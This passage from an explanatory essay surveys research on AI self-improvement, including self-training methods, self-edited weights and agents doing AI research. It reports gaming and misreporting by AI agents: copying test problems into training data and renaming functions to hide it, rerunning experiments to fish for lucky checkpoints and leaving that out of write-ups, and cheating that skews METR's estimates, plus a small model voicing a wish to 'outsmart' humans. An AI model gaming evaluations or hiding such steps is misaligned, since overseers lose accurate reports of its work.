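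The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Chiang examines the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves, according to Olsen's summary in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement exists, but at the level of human civilization rather than individuals, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that mostly agrees with him on this point.

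These arguments are hard to reconcile with the claim that frozen weights limit AI. If human ability comes mostly from tools and culture, people can keep becoming more capable while their brains stay the same, and the same should hold for a model whose weights stay fixed. Chollet does deny that this self-reinforcing progress becomes explosive. In the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that any problem-solving process can be sped up, but that another part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. In the 2017 essay he added that science progresses at a roughly steady pace despite each generation's better tools, because students have more to learn and researchers have to specialize more narrowly.

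In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, largely agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science but thought its causes were specific to humans. Every new human has to start learning from scratch, whereas a machine can copy what another machine knows. People also cooperate inefficiently because speech is slow. For example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters.

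Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but don't have faster computers. He thought progress might then speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still be enormous. The 50 is a guess, but he is right that a bottleneck can greatly reduce a gain without eliminating it. Finding out how much of the gain is left takes measurement.

The comparison with people has a weakness that affects both sides. Like the agent that Dupoux and colleagues propose, people have a fixed design but never stop learning, and they take in their culture by learning. A frozen model is more like a well-read colleague who can't form new memories and has to consult notes about everything that happened since graduation. Human history therefore shows how far a fixed design can go with a brain that learns. It is weaker evidence about fixed weights, and the failed attempts to carry harness gains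 from task to task suggest that the difference matters.

However, a developer can keep a machine's tools and replace the model that uses them, which a society cannot do with its members' brains. The harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked even better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need years of schooling to use it.

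## What happens when a model chooses its own training data and updates?

Several research teams have let a model take over part of its training by writing its own examples, setting its own exercises, grading its own answers or changing its own weights. If models fail to improve mainly because people control their training, giving models some of that control should make a large difference.

### SEAL

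*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material, called a self-edit, much as students turn a textbook into notes before an exam. SEAL rewards the model when training on a self-edit improves its performance.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and short passages from a reading-comprehension dataset.

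1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The software trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying five lists for each passage, the software keeps the list that led to the best answers and trains the original model to write more like it.

In symbols, SEAL looks for weights θ that maximize

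$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SE}\sim \mathrm{LM}_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(\mathrm{SE},\tau,\theta)\,\big], \qquad \theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta,\mathrm{SE})$$

where C is the passage, τ the questions about it and SE the self-edit. SFT is ordinary training on examples, which turns θ into the copy's weights θ′, and r depends on how well the copy does on τ. A list that helps an early version of the model may be useless to a later one, so each round needs fresh lists from the current model.

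The table gives the share of questions answered correctly after training on one passage, and after training on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

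Training on the passage alone produced almost no improvement. For a single passage, about half of the total gain came from adding lists, and the rest came from learning to write better ones. After two rounds, the small model's lists worked slightly better than those of the much stronger GPT-4.1, but further rounds added less and less. The model controlled only the wording of its examples. People tuned the learning settings and supplied the questions that defined success.

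A second experiment gave the model control over those settings. The tasks came from ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. A Llama model with a billion weights chose how to make extra examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens counted toward the loss. After practice on 11 puzzles, the model was tested on eight new ones, and its choices led to the right answer in 72.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 20% before practice.

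However, a single configuration that people devised solved all eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that good settings could solve, so neither result is much evidence about ARC as a whole. But in this case the model would have done better if people had kept control of the settings.

SEAL also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one self-edit means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five lists for each and three repetitions requires 750 of these runs, which take about six hours on two high-end processors. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that most self-training methods avoid this by using feedback that is quick to compute, such as the result of running code.

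### Learning without forgetting

In those experiments, each copy learned its material separately. When Zweiger and colleagues had one model learn eight passages in a row, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge across the same weights, so an update for a new fact also disturbs old ones. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

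IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the usual remedies for forgetting into three groups. Replay mixes old material, real or regenerated, into the new training. Regularization limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Other methods add capacity for each new skill. Google's Nested Learning instead updates different parts of a network at different speeds. Its prototype did better than a standard transformer on several benchmarks, but IBM researcher Gabe Goodhart says the results do not resolve forgetting.

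*CLaaS* (2026) uses a form of replay to learn from an agent's experience while it is in use. It also cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, so making models bigger may not be enough to prevent it.

Companies also keep weights fixed because of testing. Before releasing a model, they test its safety and its compatibility with other software, and those tests certify only the weights tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification matters more than the computing time, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file. Goodhart likewise says that static weights help people trust a model, because what worked yesterday should work today. So frozen weights are partly a commercial choice, and a company willing to repeat its tests could update a model more often.

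Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public record doesn't show this yet, and GPT-6 Astra's weights are still ordinarily frozen.

### Absolute Zero

SEAL needs people to supply passages and questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model set and solve its own programming exercises, with Python as the verifier.

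Each exercise has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds the digits of a number, so that 472 gives 13. The model may have to predict the 13, find an input that produces it (85 also works), or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

1. The model sees some of its earlier exercises and proposes a different one.
2. Python runs the program twice. The exercise counts only if the program finishes without an error, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output both times.
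3. The same model tries to solve the exercise several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct solutions and for setting exercises of a useful difficulty.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the exercise is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

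An exercise solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. Impossible and trivial exercises earn nothing.

The process started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human text in pretraining, so the "zero" applies only to this phase of training.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized in code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, even though it had practiced only on code. Its combined score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model that had learned from problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

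A Llama model gained only 3.2 points. In one chain of reasoning, it wrote that it wanted to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange sentence from a small model is weak evidence about its goals, but Zhao and colleagues sensibly conclude that this kind of training still needs oversight.

Python both screens the exercises and grades the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed each function separately to find out which matters more. Their model correctly predicted a program's output about 14% of the time before training and 71% after training with both functions in place. When they kept the screening but based the reward on how well the model's answers agreed with one another, it still reached 67%. Without the screening, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

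The unscreened exercises included programs whose output changed from run to run, so they had no stable right answer. Rewarding agreement then taught the model to give the same answer every time, correct or not. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, grading by the interpreter was enough to prevent collapse. The model could not relax this check, so the result is roughly what one would expect from Wang, Dorchen and Jin's theorem.

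### When the model is also the judge

Python can't grade advice or a letter of complaint, so in self-rewarding training the model grades its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each request and give each answer three scores out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

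After the first stage, which used examples from people, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9% of requests in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Two rounds of self-rewarding raised this to 15.4% and then 20.4%. But the model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had, which fits the theory of sharpening.

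The model was also supposed to become a better judge, which would have let the process continue longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) measured how often such a judge agreed with people. Over four rounds, agreement was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. Also training the model to judge raised agreement to 66.6% in the second round, but it was back at 63.0% by the fourth. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judging Llama model's win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round. Unlike in Absolute Zero, there was no outside check on the model's grades.

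### How many rounds do the gains last?

Researchers built many successors to these methods in 2026, and most improve quickly and then plateau. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes the plateau to exercises that gradually become trivial or unsolvable.

R-Zero, for example, resembles Absolute Zero but treats the most common answer as correct instead of checking answers with Python. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) ran it for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and then declined, and common warning signs, such as the variety of the answers, didn't reveal this.

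In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), the performance of an agent that works with images peaked by round 6. The accuracy of the questions and answers the agent wrote for its own training, as judged by another model, fell from 68.5% to 43.6%. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) improved for two rounds, after which the results depended on model size.

Some plateaus come from a shortage of data. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model that learned to reason about geographic images without labels improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds, with the last round adding only half a percentage point. Further improvement was possible with a larger pool of data, so the method had not reached its limit.

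The labels a model makes for itself can also become more accurate. *J-Zero* (2026) trains its judge partly on the assumption that splitting a question into parts gives a better answer than tackling it all at once. This assumption held in 21% of comparisons in the first round, more than half from the fourth round on, and 70 to 80% in later rounds.

The longest recorded run of this kind, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), went through its target theorems in Lean more than 230 times. One copy of the model proved theorems, another wrote practice theorems related to those still unsolved, and a third judged the quality of the practice theorems. Without these safeguards, the practice theorems got worse as training went on. People had chosen the target theorems, and Lean checked every proof.

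The amount of training in a round can vary widely between papers, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the runs that relied on the model's own labels peaked within about six rounds, while the much longer run had a reliable verifier. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) tries to extend such verification to longer tasks by having software check each subtask separately.

### Changing the weights directly

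A model can also change its weights without any training data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session where it could read and overwrite its own weights. The model could run itself 20 times to test its changes, but the researchers blocked the usual training methods.

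Many of the model's answers failed because they never ended. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. In one session, the model compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction u in which they differed. It then weakened this direction by 5% in two of its weight matrices:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\, u u^{\top} W$$

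Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later series of eight sessions, the best change raised one timing setting in many layers and increased accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer answers ran out of tokens, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The abstract's claim that the model "keeps getting better" overstates the result. The model withdrew its change in five of the eight sessions. Every session also started from the original weights, so although the eighth change was the best, it did not build on the earlier ones.

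The results depended heavily on model size. A model with 9 billion weights added random noise to itself, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. The larger model could partly repair a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged one. This is impressive given that the best sessions each took only a few hours on one processor, though nobody has shown that such changes can accumulate.

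### How much did control matter?

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the architecture and the computing budget. The table shows how they divided the other training conditions.

| Method | What the model controlled | What researchers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL, new facts | Wording of the training examples | Passages, questions, learning settings, reward, update method |
| SEAL, puzzles | Types of extra examples, learning rate, number of passes, tokens counted in the loss | Puzzles, list of options, reward, update method |
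| Absolute Zero | Exercises and their difficulty, attempted solutions | Types of exercise, Python checks, reward formulas, update method |
| Self-rewarding | Answers and grades | Starting examples, grading criteria, source of new requests, update method |
| Direct weight changes | New values for the weights, whether to submit them | Starting weights, practice problems, tools, number of runs, final test |

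The way a model turns data into new weights usually stays the same. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, observes that in a large group of methods, researchers put their ingenuity into producing the data and keep the update simple and stable.

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues tested how much a model benefits from learning to choose its data well. They trained a version that was rewarded only for solving exercises, not for setting good ones. It averaged 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full method and 39.8% before training. So 5.6 points of the full method's 7-point gain did not require training the model to set better exercises.

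The exercises in this version still came from the same improving model. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) found that gains were limited and some scores fell when the model that set the exercises was frozen. Exercises apparently need to change as the learner improves, but rewarding a model for setting them well adds only a little. Screening the exercises made a far larger difference in Pu and colleagues' experiments.

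### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model that learns to finish its answers is making better use of an ability it already has. Critics suspect that reinforcement learning does little more than this. If they are right, a model that trains itself would soon reach the limit of the abilities it gained in pretraining. They test the idea by giving the model from before reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. If it eventually finds the same solutions as the trained model, training has made those solutions more likely but hasn't created them.

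*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed during training. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

Some 2026 evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model's success rate was 23.5% with one attempt, but it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three. The effect of training also seems concentrated at a few places in an answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*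 (2026) reports that earlier studies recovered most of a trained model's accuracy by inserting its choices at those places into the original model's answers.

Agents that use tools over many steps have given a different result. In *KARL* (2026), an agent did better with two attempts after three rounds of reinforcement learning than the original did with 16. Longer training may matter too, since 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% in the study of the 29 problems. That study concluded that sustained training can add some real reasoning ability.

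The answer also depends on what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) treats an ability as new only if the original model could never succeed, however many attempts it had. But a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any proof by chance, and hardly any ability would qualify as new. For practical purposes, a model that goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in ten has gained a new ability.

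*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities can arise from improvements in old ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time, even though none of the steps is new.

In experiments in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer helped only models that could already reach some complete solutions. Mastering the separate steps was not enough. After researchers taught the models to combine steps, reinforcement learning led to large gains. The paper therefore argues that it makes little sense to ask whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without saying what the model can already do.

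This explains much of the disagreement, because studies that start from different models can get opposite results and still be correct. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that reward can help create abilities when a system also searches, interacts with its surroundings or receives new information.

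## Can AI agents do the research that improves AI models?

A model with frozen weights may still be able to train other models. An agent can write training code, run it on rented processors, read the results and decide what to try next. Any improvement is in the other model, since the agent's own weights don't change. If agents can do all of this well, the argument for a limit on self-improvement fails, because it assumes that people are needed for this work.

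Several teams have tested AI agents on parts of this research under controlled conditions. The results range from a 52-fold speedup to a paper that its reviewer scored one out of six.

### Making a training program faster

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

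The human figure measures how far a person gets in a working day, and an expert with a month would presumably get much further. The test is also weak evidence of how much faster a company's real training runs could become, since engineers have already spent years tuning those. But the task stayed the same while the result rose from 3 to 52 in eleven months, so Claude clearly became much better at it.

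A program can become faster without a new idea about learning. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes this distinction using the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. It counts Muon, a new way of updating the weights, among the deep contributions. Human researchers contributed Muon in October 2024, cutting the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The essay also describes an AI method that made a piece of code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set that task said the method's strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better".

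### Weak supervisors and strong models

In another study, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face this problem themselves if they have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The study measured success as the share of a gap:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

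Here s is the strong model's score after training under weak supervision. The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, a method that recovers 23% of the gap between them gives s = 64.6, and one that recovers 97% gives s = 79.4.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and designed every experiment themselves. Their combined work took 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers kept normal hours, the agents had about ten times as much working time. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

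The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Some of their methods may have exploited peculiarities of the small test, a risk in any search that tests many ideas against one score. Methods that people develop on small models often fail to transfer too.

### Post-training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train a model from start to finish. The agent gets a small open model that has only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve on, an internet connection and ten hours on one high-end processor, but no starting code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, alter the test or submit a different model. The test covers all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

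The untrained models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. (The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' training helped least, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling.)

Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. One untrained model scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test, well below the 25% expected from guessing. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%, only about five points less than the best agent achieved with ten hours of work.

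The logs still contain examples of competent work. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B model to program. Its initial training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the number to 20,000, found a missing file that had broken the evaluation, and trained the model again. Gemma's score rose from zero to 37.3%, and running Claude cost $4.62.

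The developers used thousands of processor-hours, but their models have to be good at many things, while an agent can focus on one benchmark. This focus helped most with function calling, where the model has to write an exactly correct command for a tool. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B's score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Agents also cheated. A language model checked every run for cheating, and flagged runs got only the untrained model's score. Opus 4.6, the best agent, had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying.

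By November, newer agents were scoring much higher. The table gives results from *TrainExplorer* (2026) for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Science questions | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
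| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so Sol closed about 79% of the gap to the developer's version. In the March results, which covered all four models, the best agent closed 36%. Sol is still furthest behind in creative writing, which has no answer key.

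Other teams have raised scores by giving the agent a more structured procedure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) mentions one system that keeps a tree of data-preparation attempts and another that separates planning, training and evaluation into steps. RSI-Dojo itself produces many practice tasks so that a model can learn post-training as a skill. A model that learned this skill well could then help train its successor.

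### Refining a plan or replacing it

A benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent chose a good approach or carried out a mediocre one well. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, went through the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to separate the two. They define an agent's strategy as its training algorithm, its source of data and its sequence of training stages. Everything else, such as the learning rate, the data format and bug fixes, counts as execution. The distance between the agent's score V and the best possible score V* then has two parts:

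$$V^* - V = \underbrace{\big(V^* - V^*(s_1)\big)}_{\text{strategy}} + \underbrace{\big(V^*(s_1) - V\big)}_{\text{execution}}$$

where V*(s₁) is the best score that the agent's opening strategy could reach. Suppose the best possible score is 90, the opening strategy could reach 75, and the agent gets 70. Better tuning can then win back 5 points, but the other 15 require a different strategy.

Across 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, agents changed strategy 74 times, or 2.1%. They mostly began with their usual strategy, whatever the benchmark. Claude Code usually adjusted all of a model's weights using worked examples, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small set of weights. Claude Code never changed strategy on function-calling tasks, which can be sensible because its usual method works well there. Agents also rarely changed strategy in competition mathematics, at no more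 than about 11% for any agent, even though the final scores were close to zero.

Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution. That seems generous for the whole set of runs, since only 900 of the 1,338 included a command that verifiably started training.

A further experiment tested whether more support would make an agent switch approaches. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had ten hours on four processors to train a model with 1.7 billion weights. It was given a research journal, a library of training know-how and a second agent that diagnosed its results. With this support, it closed 75.1% of the gap to the developer's version, up from 48.6%. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming benchmark, the agent noted in its journal that worked examples had stopped helping, and it wrote a script for reinforcement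 learning but never ran it.

A single instruction from a person worked better. The researchers copied a run partway through, told the agent to switch to a strategy they named, and gave it the same remaining budget as the original run. The copy did better on all three benchmarks, including by 17.44 points in school mathematics. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it always chose to carry on as before. So the agent could carry out the better strategy but did not choose it.

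The researchers chose when to interrupt and which alternative strategy to use, and they ran each benchmark only once. The experiment therefore shows that a better strategy was available, but not how often an interruption would help. They used an older model because in early trials others, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, had either given erratic results or trained on test questions.

### Inventing a training method

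Knowing when to drop a strategy is of little use if no known alternative is good enough, so the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 processor-hours, no internet access and the task of developing a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their work was compared with SDPO, a recent post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

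Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The 15% figure compares results after similar amounts of time. On a generous reading Sol's figure was 35%, but its method slowed training. Sol's gain also seems to have come from older techniques that it had access to.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Epoch excluded these gains, but a company that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

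Knowing about SDPO wasn't enough either. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch had built the test, and both had apparently learned about the method in training. Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it didn't credit. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Coming up with an idea is only part of the difficulty, since even a good idea can take a lot of patient work to succeed.

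This standard is demanding because Epoch chose SDPO after human researchers had succeeded with it, and most human research projects don't produce anything comparable. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean that an agent is 15% as good as a typical researcher. Anthropic has also deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, so Fable 5's result may understate what the company's models can do.

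### Six days to write a paper

Unlike InnovationEval, which gave agents a score to raise, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave them only research questions to answer. There were two, each taken from an unpublished paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model is meant to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for processors and full access to the web. For each question, a researcher who had co-written the original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

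The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders also thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and a good idea can easily fail on one of these. Suppose a new method really raises accuracy from 50% to 52%. If a researcher tests the old and new methods on a separate set of 100 questions each, the new one will fail to score higher about four times in ten. With 10,000 questions each, this will almost never happen.

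In the project on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not exist, a conclusion that the grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer in the harness never accepted any of the agents' drafts, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same problems recurred, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

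Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections as the graders, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

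Blind reviewers have rated AI-written papers more favorably. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, which wrote three papers for a 2025 conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference review is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

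### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, the evaluation organization, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has each model attempt them. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where t is how long a task takes a person and b is how steeply the chance falls. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, and METR calls h the model's time horizon.

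METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and they are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

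These numbers are rough. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were few failures to show where its limit was.

In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

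### What a fixed score changes

Agents do best when someone else has decided what counts as an improvement and a program can measure it. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, where systems with stronger verifiers improved themselves more. Poor judgment does much less harm when there is a fixed score, because bad ideas fail the test. An agent with an open question has to decide which dataset is a fair test, how much evidence is enough and when to start again, and it may not discover a mistake in these decisions until someone reads the paper.

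But a fixed score isn't enough. Epoch's task had one and the agents failed, while Anthropic's agents succeeded at a task that also required them to design their own experiments. Part of the difference may come from the human work used for comparison. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had spent about a week on the problem, and its speed test uses a person's result after four to eight hours. Epoch compared its agents with a finished, successful paper, and the graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on their questions. Agents tend to do better than people who have spent hours or days on a problem but worse than those who have spent months, so the amount of human work in the comparison may matter as much as whether the task has a fixed score.

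If length were the only obstacle, models might soon be able to do a research project that takes a person 500 hours. That is about 18 times METR's 27-hour horizon, a gap that models would close in about 15 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. But METR measured the 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows whether the same trend holds for choosing a good research design.

The models in the research tests are also several months old, and more recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

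Some of the agents' failures look like effects of frozen weights. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents acknowledged rules at the start of a project and ignored them days later. They also cite a test in which leading models kept notes over 30 rounds of a complicated board game and did not improve. Lim and colleagues suggest that recent results gradually distract agents from the question of whether a strategy is still worth the remaining budget. These failures give some support to the idea that good AI research requires learning on the job, as Patel's critique of current models would suggest.

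But the agent that ignored 21 suggestions about strategy had the evidence in its journal and the advice in front of it. It mainly failed to act on this information rather than to remember it, and ordinary training before release might correct that. Lim and colleagues propose copying many runs partway through, letting one copy of each continue while the other switches strategy, and using the results as a training signal. This would give the decision to change strategy a fixed score too.

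## Is AI already speeding up the development of its successors?

AI is very probably already speeding up the development of its successors at Anthropic. METR studied the company for eleven weeks and estimated in November 2026 that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Agents that fail at a whole research project can still speed up development, because in a company they work with people who choose the question and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

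Anthropic's own figures are much larger, in one case 45. Most of them measure how much work gets done, which can rise a lot without the models improving any faster.

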